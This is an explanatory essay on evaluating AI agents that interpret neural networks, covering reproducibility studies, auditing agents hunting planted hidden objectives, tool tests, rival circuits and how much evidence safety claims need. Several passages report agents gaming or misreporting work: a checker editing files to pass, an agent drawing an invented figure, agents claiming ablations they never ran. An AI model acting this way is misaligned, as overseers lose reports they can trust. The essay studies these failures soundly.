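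In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was common at the time found activity in 16 of 8,064 small regions. Each region had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test by luck, so chance alone would produce about eight false positives. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active regions remained.

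Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, SAEs and even some causal methods can return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. One example is the SAE labels that scored about as well on untrained Pythia models as on trained ones.

Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher should say which other explanations could have produced the same data, test the preferred one against them and report how uncertain the result is. Suppose a search finds a circuit that reproduces 80% of a network's behaviour, and the researcher then runs the same search on 200 copies of the network with random weights. If 30 of them also yield a circuit that scores 80% or more, the original finding is weak, because the search succeeds about 15% of the time even in networks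 that have learned nothing. If none do, chance is a much less likely explanation.

Beating random networks rules out only one alternative, though. A trained network may contain several circuits that reproduce its behaviour equally well, and the comparison can't show which one is the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues regard this as an important reason the field is prone to false discoveries. Telling the circuits apart requires an intervention whose predicted result differs between them, not just more data of the same type.

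Barez and colleagues list several other recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims. One group has since measured how far a sample of interpretability research falls short.

### Thirty research outputs, rerun

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 research outputs, each with a report and its code. An AI agent produced 20 of them, ten by trying to reproduce a known result and ten by investigating an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by human researchers.

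The team built a checker, also an AI agent, that reads the report, reruns the code and answers a list of yes/no questions. It checked each output three times. Three human experts, who all co-wrote the study, also split the outputs among themselves and reviewed them with the same list, taking an average of 2.2 hours per output.

Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, which covers whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together. It would be easy to read this as "80% of the conclusions are wrong", but that isn't what the figures measure. An output counted as failing if it failed any one question in any of the three runs. Here are five of the coherence checks:

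| Problem | Outputs affected | What it means for the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No error bars or significance tests | 80% | It may be right, but the reader can't tell how much is chance |
| The code doesn't carry out the whole plan | 23% | Part of the promised evidence is missing |
| A choice or conclusion isn't justified | 23% | Anything from an arbitrary threshold to a claim the data contradict |
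| The effect is very small | 7% | It rests on a marginal difference |
| The conclusion doesn't match the recorded results | about 3% | It is unsupported, and probably false |

The last figure follows from the average of the five checks, which Bai and colleagues report as 27.3%. That allows one failure in 30 outputs.

All 20 of the agent's outputs and 4 of the 10 human projects lacked error bars or an equivalent. That is 24 of 30, or 80%, the same as the share with any coherence failure, so missing statistics account for the whole headline figure. The omission is a real weakness, but adding error bars to a correct result doesn't change the result.

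Most reproducibility failures concerned code. Models didn't load, arrays had the wrong shape or software packages were missing, and the agent often fixed these errors a few lines later. The checker and the human experts also judged whether the code repeated itself, which wouldn't make a finding false, and they agreed only 30–40% of the time.

Some code problems do affect the evidence. In a study of how a model predicts acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model, but the checker got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The true figure was better than the reported one, but a reader couldn't have known that. One human project reported that its method withstood attacks but didn't include the code for the attacks. The result may be correct, but nobody can check it from the released materials.

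The clearest false conclusion came from an agent that was trying to reproduce the indirect-object circuit. It measured how much of the model's preference for the right name ("Mary" over "John") its circuit kept:

preference with the circuit alone / preference with the full model × 100 = −4.2%

If the full model scores "Mary" 3 points above "John", a circuit at 100% would do the same, and one at 0% would score the two names equally. At −4.2%, the circuit scores "John" about 0.13 points above "Mary", so it doesn't reproduce the behaviour it was supposed to explain. The agent still reported that the result "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published answer, which would explain its confidence despite its own data.

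This claim would be wrong even if its code had run perfectly. For someone who only wants to know whether to believe an explanation, the −4.2% figure therefore matters more than missing packages.

The number of unsupported conclusions is probably higher than one. In a study of unanswerable questions, removing the agent's circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts. This contradicts the agent's claim that the circuit is important, but the checker recorded it as a problem of justification. The checker also missed an error that a human expert caught, in which an agent presented an effect from one task, translation, as an average over several.

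The human experts found 87 problems in total. The checker found 67 of these and 51 others. If the experts and the checker had found problems independently, both would have missed about 15 more. The real number is probably higher, because reviewers with the same list of questions are likely to miss the same problems. The human projects passed 79% of the checks and the agent's outputs passed 75%, so the agent was not much worse by this measure.

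A checker can have the same faults as the agents it checks. Early versions of this checker sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes similar behaviour in the company's own research agents. When one agent couldn't download a dataset, it drew a figure of the trend it expected. Others accepted an accuracy of 100% that came from a bug. Goodfire doesn't say how often this happened, and its examples involve older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.

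### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can measure an agent's success rate more directly by training a model to behave in a particular way and asking the agent to find the behavior without telling it what it is. In July 2025, Anthropic tested its investigator agent this way on a model it had trained to have a hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of runs. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. In an earlier exercise, three of four human teams had found a hidden objective of this kind.

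The pooled figure is less impressive than it looks. If runs were independent, five of them would include at least one right answer half the time, but someone would still have to recognise which of the five reports was right. Anthropic had better results with two agents that had narrower tasks. One built tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of its tests measured the intended behaviour. The other held hundreds of conversations with test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

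Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise much larger with *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour has four versions, because they planted it with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess.

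The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned a target, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts written by another model | 58.0% |

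Honesty steering did harm because it often made models output confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. So a tool that reads or changes a model's internals can make an investigation worse even if it works roughly as intended.

A run counted as successful if any of its ten guesses was right. With the best tool, 58% of runs succeeded. If each successful run contained one correct guess, only about 6% of all guesses counted as correct. Some of the others may also have been true of the model, because Sheshadri and colleagues hadn't removed the quirks it already had.

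The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Nobody knows which method produces behaviour more like the kind that arises by accident.

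Tools that read a model's internal activity sometimes helped a lot on the easier models. In one group of models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, and 14 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity). But it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two tools that only used prompts.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

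Planted behaviours may be unusually easy for such tools. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a secret word, that word can show up in its activity even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an agent only has to notice the word that doesn't belong. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually visible in the prompt.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the tools on ordinary behaviour. They collected surprising responses from models and changed the prompts to find out what had caused each one. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The names `max` and `min` had misled it, since it got the range wrong in only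 1 of 30 responses after the researchers' agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`.

A second agent then received the original conversation and one proposed change, and had to estimate how likely the change was to make a large difference. Some agents could also use one of three tools on the model's activity: an activation oracle, an SAE with labelled features, or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of the activity at a given word.

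None of the tools helped. The score was the chance that an agent rates a true claim above a false one. On Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The largest gain would mean ranking one more pair correctly in 250. Results were similar with a second target model and with agents from three companies.

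The tools improved the agents' answers in some cases and worsened them in others. In the `randomNum` case, one tool's output gave a useful hint by describing Gemma as probably "generating a random integer between min and max". But the outputs mostly named things already in the conversation. For the changes that mattered, a language model judged that the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

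Several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want the method to fail. The original paper, *Activation Oracles* (2025), had warned that the answers were not always reliable and that the oracles were poor at judging their own confidence. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the answers are often too vague to refute, and that the oracles confidently make up details when pressed for them. It also reports that some apparent successes only paraphrase text near the word being examined.

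The agents in this test could read the network's activity but not change it, because patching or steering comes close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence against explanations based on reading activity, but not against those based on interventions, such as HYVE's better ones.

Defenders of the tools can also say that they are for suggesting hypotheses, not for testing them. Even for that purpose, natural-language autoencoders may have added less than published accounts imply. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which such a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. In every case, both models named the published cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, there were only four cases, and guessing is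 easier once someone has picked out the behaviour.

A better reason to keep using the tools is that AI companies mostly use them on questions that changing the prompt can't settle cleanly, such as whether a model knew it was hiding something. These behaviours are more complicated than a coding mistake and might leave clearer traces. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but point out that claims about such behaviours often contain a prediction. For example, "The model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed permissions had it viewed doing so as illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims of this kind as suggestive until the tools do better on predictions that people can check.

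### Mechanist's theory of belief

Some agents now propose general theories as well as labels. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that draws hypotheses from a database of about 13,000 studies, tests them with a library of 32 methods and revises them. Its results include what they call a mechanism theory of belief.

Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. A model should answer "New Jersey" if asked where the final is, and "Los Angeles" if asked what James believes. In the small model Pythia-1B, Mechanist found separate attention heads that matter for the two questions:

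| Heads switched off | Correct about the fact | Correct about the belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 86% |
| Head 1 in layer 4 | 71% | 34% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 21% | 100% |

This is good causal evidence that the heads do different things. Switching off random heads changed little, and the system found similar heads in another model family, OLMo.

It's weaker evidence that the heads have anything to do with belief. A model that always repeated the city in the prompt would get every belief question right and every factual question wrong, which is close to the result in the last row. Perhaps one head copies from the prompt and the other three recall facts. A prompt that says James lives in Los Angeles, and then asks where he lives, would help test this. If the head in layer 4 matters just as much there, "copying" is a better label than "belief".

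Wang and colleagues report no test of the theory by an outside group. They evaluated Mechanist by giving it the main claim from each of 16 recent papers, without the papers, and asking it to test the claims. Three human experts scored the quality of its data, design, execution and analysis, and the averages ranged from 83% to 92%. Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower. The scores rate good practice and don't measure how many of the claims turned out to be true. Because all the claims came from published papers, the evaluation also gives little evidence of how often Mechanist would reject a false one.

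Another of Mechanist's findings is that a student model can pick up unsafe laboratory habits from a teacher model's advice, even when a filter has kept only the advice it classified as safe. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of the questions, compared with 18.3% for a student that learned from an ordinary teacher. An outside group would first have to clear up some details. The teacher is Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix, which matters because such experiments normally start the teacher and the student from the same model. The filter was also a single language model and may have missed some unsafe advice, in which case the student could have learned the habits directly from that advice.

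### Is there a confirmation rate?

Nobody can say how often explanations of neural networks hold up in general. For human-made explanations, it is unknown how many published claims have been retested. For agents, the available percentages measure other things. HYVE gave 79% of components the right role with its best model, but these were in tiny networks built from programs. AuditBench measures whether at least one of ten guesses finds a secret. The 80% from Bai and colleagues mostly counts missing error bars.

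Karvonen and colleagues produced the closest figure to a real confirmation rate as a by-product of their work. Before using their claims about prompts, they had an agent read a short description of each prompt change, recreate it in its own way and measure the effect. Across five datasets, 89% of the claims (6,179 of 6,966) held up.

That is a high rate for a large number of claims, but the claims were easy to confirm. The researchers had already dropped claims with a vague cause. They had also kept only changes with a large effect (at least 50 percentage points) or a small one (at most 15), so borderline results couldn't lower the rate. About half of the claims were that a change makes little difference. The second test also came from the same project as the first.

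The 89% also applies only to statements like "renaming the inputs stops the error". The investigating agent then wrote a full explanation of each behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these to be partly wrong or to leave out an important cause. Even the full explanations are about how a model responds to its prompt. Nobody has yet published a comparable rate for claims about what a neuron, head or feature does inside an ordinary language model.

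## Deciding how far to trust an agent's explanation

Without a confirmation rate for explanations of neurons, heads and features, a reader has to use other evidence to estimate how likely an explanation is to be right. The record of older discovery systems could help if neural networks are enough like the planets, molecules and yeast those systems studied. Networks are much easier to study in several ways.

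### Cheap and exact experiments

In the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Most of the experiments need only a model and some computing power, standard tools already exist, and an agent can check a causal claim by changing the network. Adam had to grow many cultures of each yeast strain because no two cultures are identical. An interpretability agent can run a network twice on the same input, changing one neuron between runs, and know that nothing else differed. It can also read every number inside the network, whereas the A-Lab's critics had to reconstruct measurements from published graphs. Researchers can also plant a mechanism in a network and see whether an agent finds it.

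Experiments this exact can settle some claims at a predictable cost, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. Suppose the claim is that some pair of attention heads carries an answer. The test uses activation patching and counts how often the model's answer changes to match the other input. The claim holds if the success rate for some pair is above a threshold, such as 90%. To establish it with an error probability of at most α, a researcher needs on average at least this many experiments:

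log(1/α) / D*

D* is the information that an average experiment provides against the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false. If α is 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, so a D* of 0.03 requires at least 100 experiments. For claims like this one, D* shrinks with the square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold, so halving the gap raises the minimum to 400 experiments. If D* is zero, no number of experiments is enough.

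He and colleagues registered 223 claims about seven language models, predicted the resources needed to test each one, and certified 220 of them. That is an excellent record, but the claims were unusually precise. A claim like "some pair of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time" includes a number to test, unlike "this head represents belief".

Experiments that are easy to run also help only if the agent runs them. Chenhao Tan reports that some agents claimed to have removed parts of a network when their code had not removed anything. He thinks the bottleneck is now reviewing agents' work and deciding whether to trust it.

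### One network, many explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of a tiny network that computes XOR. The output of XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several recipes for it, including these two:

- (A or B), and not (A and B)
- (A and not B), or (B and not A)

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that might carry them out. They found 159 that passed every causal test, including at least one for each algorithm.

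These counts are a poor guide to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, which leaves few experiments that could separate one explanation from another. A language model accepts far more inputs and uses the same parts for many jobs. In the team's experiments, the number of explanations fell as they trained a network on more tasks, up to four. But it rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 circuit readings to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

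The problem does appear in real language models. A Goodfire essay described removing 18 neurons from a large model, which then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs. He tested three smaller models on 20 questions of this kind, each with an intermediate answer (such as Simba) on the way to the final one (such as Scar). For each question a model could answer, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on the first half of the question. He then did the same with all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

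The full group of neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do this alone. An agent that found either subset could truthfully report that the subset changes the answer, but would be wrong to call it *the* mechanism.

Yavuz's other experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on standard controls. He found 12 neurons in a small model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing, and the effect carried over to reworded questions. An agent could easily, but wrongly, conclude from this that the neurons store facts about capitals. When Yavuz gave them the activity they had on questions about other capitals, the answers barely changed. The neurons were supplying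 a signal that the model needs but that is nearly the same whichever city the question is about.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews why even the choice between two standard interventions, damaging heads and restoring them, can change the circuit that an agent finds. If a behaviour needs two heads in sequence, damaging either one breaks it, so damage reveals both. But if either head is enough, the behaviour survives damage to one of them, and the researcher has to restore heads one at a time in an already damaged network to find them.

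A single mechanism can also have several correct descriptions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* notes that equally valid explanations may differ in level of abstraction. For example, "copies the right name" and a formula for the weights could both be true of the same attention head. Other disagreements reflect gaps in what researchers know. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on the mathematics of groups, such as the ways of combining rotations. Three teams studied these networks carefully. The first explained the learned algorithm in 2023, the second argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered a different one, and the third found in 2025 that both were incomplete.

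Whether rival explanations are a problem depends on what the reader wants to do. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers may have to accept something similar. This is fine as long as the explanations agree about the case at hand. If one implies that a model will behave well on unfamiliar inputs and the other doesn't, the reader needs an experiment that distinguishes between them.

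### Shared blind spots

Usually one language model explains a second, and a third judges the explanation. Choosing a judge from a different company than the explainer may help less than expected, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guesses would match 33% of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would explain part of this overlap. But the overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

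Adding more judges may therefore help very little. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For equally accurate forecasters, the number of independent opinions that *n* of them are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

so these three were worth about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2, a typical figure for human forecasters, would be worth 2.1. The comparison may be a little unfair, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

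Using a different kind of AI judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two kinds made correlated errors too. None of these four studies tested explanations of neural networks. The danger is smaller when the judge runs an experiment, because the network's response doesn't depend on how plausible the judge rates the explanation.

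### Are current models too strong for the comparison?

BACON multiplied and divided columns of numbers. Current models prove theorems that mathematicians couldn't for decades, so it's reasonable to ask why BACON's mistakes should help us predict theirs.

The older record is nearly useless for forecasting how often agents will be wrong. A stronger model generates more hypotheses, writes code that runs and designs better tests, which should raise its success rate. But many of the older failures came from the evidence rather than from a lack of ability. Schmidt and Lipson's published score gives full marks to any formula, including one written by the best model available today. If two explanations predict the same result for every experiment in a log, even the strongest agent can't tell from that log which one is right. A stronger agent is more likely to think of an experiment that would distinguish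 them, but somebody still has to check that the agent ran it.

Using a stronger model can also make matters worse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when the data fit several explanations, the risk of finding a false one grows with the size and complexity of the hypothesis space. That risk is greater for a language model, which can state almost anything, than it was for BACON, which could state very few laws. If better models also share more of their errors, checking one model with another becomes less reliable as their explanations become more persuasive.

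The record of earlier discovery systems is most useful as a list of things to check. Results from current agents on networks with known answers give a much better estimate of how often agents fail, even though those networks may be easier than ordinary ones.

### How fast to automate

Some researchers think agents could soon take over much of this work. One is Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped develop the study of individual neurons at OpenAI. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that networks are far easier to interpret than the field believed, and that researchers should study neurons directly and run experiments "at agentic scale". He blames much of the apparent messiness on flaws in early network designs and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early vision model were easy to interpret, but he reports that with ordinary design improvements,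 99–100% of them are.

If he is right, agents could often do without SAEs and their unstable dictionaries. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Its weak point is that a neuron can look easy to interpret and still have the wrong label, as happened with BERT.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two sharp replies. Chris Potts of Stanford said the post was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but Hilton and Cammarata could both be largely right, because a researcher might have a good label for nearly every neuron and still be unable to say how the neurons work together.

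Fazl Barez, the first author of the survey, wants automation with an expert in the loop. His *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps the expert notice that something is wrong. One of its examples shows why the expert matters. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and a model diagnoses a lung infection. The imagined system explains that the model gave too little weight to the flight and so missed the more probable diagnosis, jet lag. The explanation correctly identifies the neglected fact but draws a dangerous conclusion from it, because jet lag doesn't make people breathless. A doctor would worry about a blood clot in the lungs, which long flights make more likely and which can kill.

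Two leading laboratories have meanwhile lowered their ambitions for complete explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering networks to problems where it can measure progress. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason he gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Waiting for perfect explanations is therefore risky too.

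### Working out a degree of belief

The numbers in the rest of this section are illustrative. Suppose an agent reports that a neuron detects bow ties, and a reader who is 60% sure that this is right asks for one more test. A pass should raise the reader's confidence more if wrong explanations would rarely pass the same test.

Take 100 explanations like this one, of which 60 are right. If right ones pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 30%, then 54 right and 12 wrong explanations pass, and the reader's belief after a pass should be

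54 / (54 + 12) = 82%

| Test | Right ones that pass | Wrong ones that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bow ties on dogs, dolls and gift boxes | 90% | 30% | 82% | 18% |
| More photographs of men in bow ties | 90% | 80% | 63% | 43% |

The second test provides almost no evidence for the explanation, because a neuron that responds to chins or collars would usually pass it too. A researcher can estimate how often wrong explanations pass by running the test with labels taken from other neurons.

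Running the second test again would add even less. Suppose the first test has raised the reader's belief to 82%, and the reader repeats it. A wrong explanation that passed once probably did so for a reason, such as a ribbon in every picture, and new pictures from the same image generator may well contain ribbons too. If 90% of the wrong explanations that passed would pass again, along with 95% of the right ones, a second pass raises belief only to 83%, compared with 93% if the repeat were independent of the first test. A different kind of test, such as removing the neuron and seeing whether the network still recognises bow ties, would provide much more evidence than ten repetitions.

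It also matters how the agent arrived at its candidate. Suppose it screened 80 neurons, exactly one of which detects bow ties, with a strict test that wrong candidates pass only 5% of the time. On average 0.9 right candidates and 79 × 0.05 = 3.95 wrong ones pass. A candidate that passes is therefore right about 19% of the time:

0.9 / (0.9 + 3.95) = 19%

The chance that at least one wrong neuron passes is 98%. Someone who reads only about the winner would see that it clearly passed a strict test, and might trust the result far too much. A second strict test, independent of the first, would raise the 19% to about 80%.

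### Matching the evidence to the use

Whether 19% is good enough depends on what happens if the explanation is wrong.

| Use | Cost of a wrong explanation | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A lead for a researcher | Some wasted time | One test that could have failed, and the number of candidates screened |
| A monitor for a known behaviour | Missed cases and false alarms | Error rates on new text like the text it will monitor, including attempts to evade it |
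| A claim that a model is safe to deploy | Possibly severe harm | How much of the model the search covered, how often it finds planted mechanisms, and separate tests of behaviour |

For a researcher looking for leads, a 19% success rate may be excellent. If each candidate takes an hour to check, finding a true one takes about five hours on average. For this purpose, the agent doesn't need to rule out other explanations.

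A monitor doesn't need a unique explanation either. A feature that is reliably active when a model writes malicious code can be used to raise an alarm even if its label is slightly wrong or another feature would work as well. The monitor's usefulness depends on how often it misses real cases and how often it goes off on ordinary text. If the behaviour is rare, most alarms can be false. These rates can also change after deployment. Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability tools can fail silently. A monitor that no longer tracks its concept doesn't produce an error message, so the operator has to keep testing it with known examples.

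A safety claim is the hardest to support because it is usually about something the agent didn't find. Suppose one model in ten contains a dangerous hidden mechanism, and an agent's search finds half of them without raising a false alarm. Of 100 models, the agent would clear 95, and 5 of those would be dangerous. A clean report would therefore lower the risk only from 10% to about 5%. If the search found 90% of the dangerous mechanisms, the risk would drop to about 1%.

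Measuring the search's detection rate takes many planted mechanisms. If an agent found all of 20, its true rate could still be as low as 86% (with 95% confidence), and mechanisms that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting that the search found no deception circuit among, say, the 10% of components that seemed most important, rather than that none exists. Likewise, finding no such circuit in an SAE doesn't yet show that the model lacks one. For a decision with stakes this high, interpretability can add to tests of the model's behaviour but shouldn't replace them.

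### What an agent's report should contain

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's inner workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For an agent's report, that means at least the following:

- the exact claim, with the model version, the layer and the kinds of input it covers;
- how many units and hypotheses the agent tried, and what share of the network it never examined;
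- the result it predicted before each decisive experiment, and the result it got;
- the best rival explanation, and an experiment for which the two predict different results;
- the same tests on random units and on deliberately wrong explanations;
- the code, the full log and any choices that people made along the way;
- which models wrote and judged the explanation;
- a prediction about new inputs that the reader can check.

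A reader can work through a list like this for one explanation but not for a million. For large batches, Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample, perhaps 5%, without knowing which explanations the automatic checks have flagged. If an agent labelled 10,000 features, the experts would review 500. If they rejected 50, the error rate for the whole batch would probably be between 7.5% and 13%, assuming the experts tested the labels against the network instead of just reading them.
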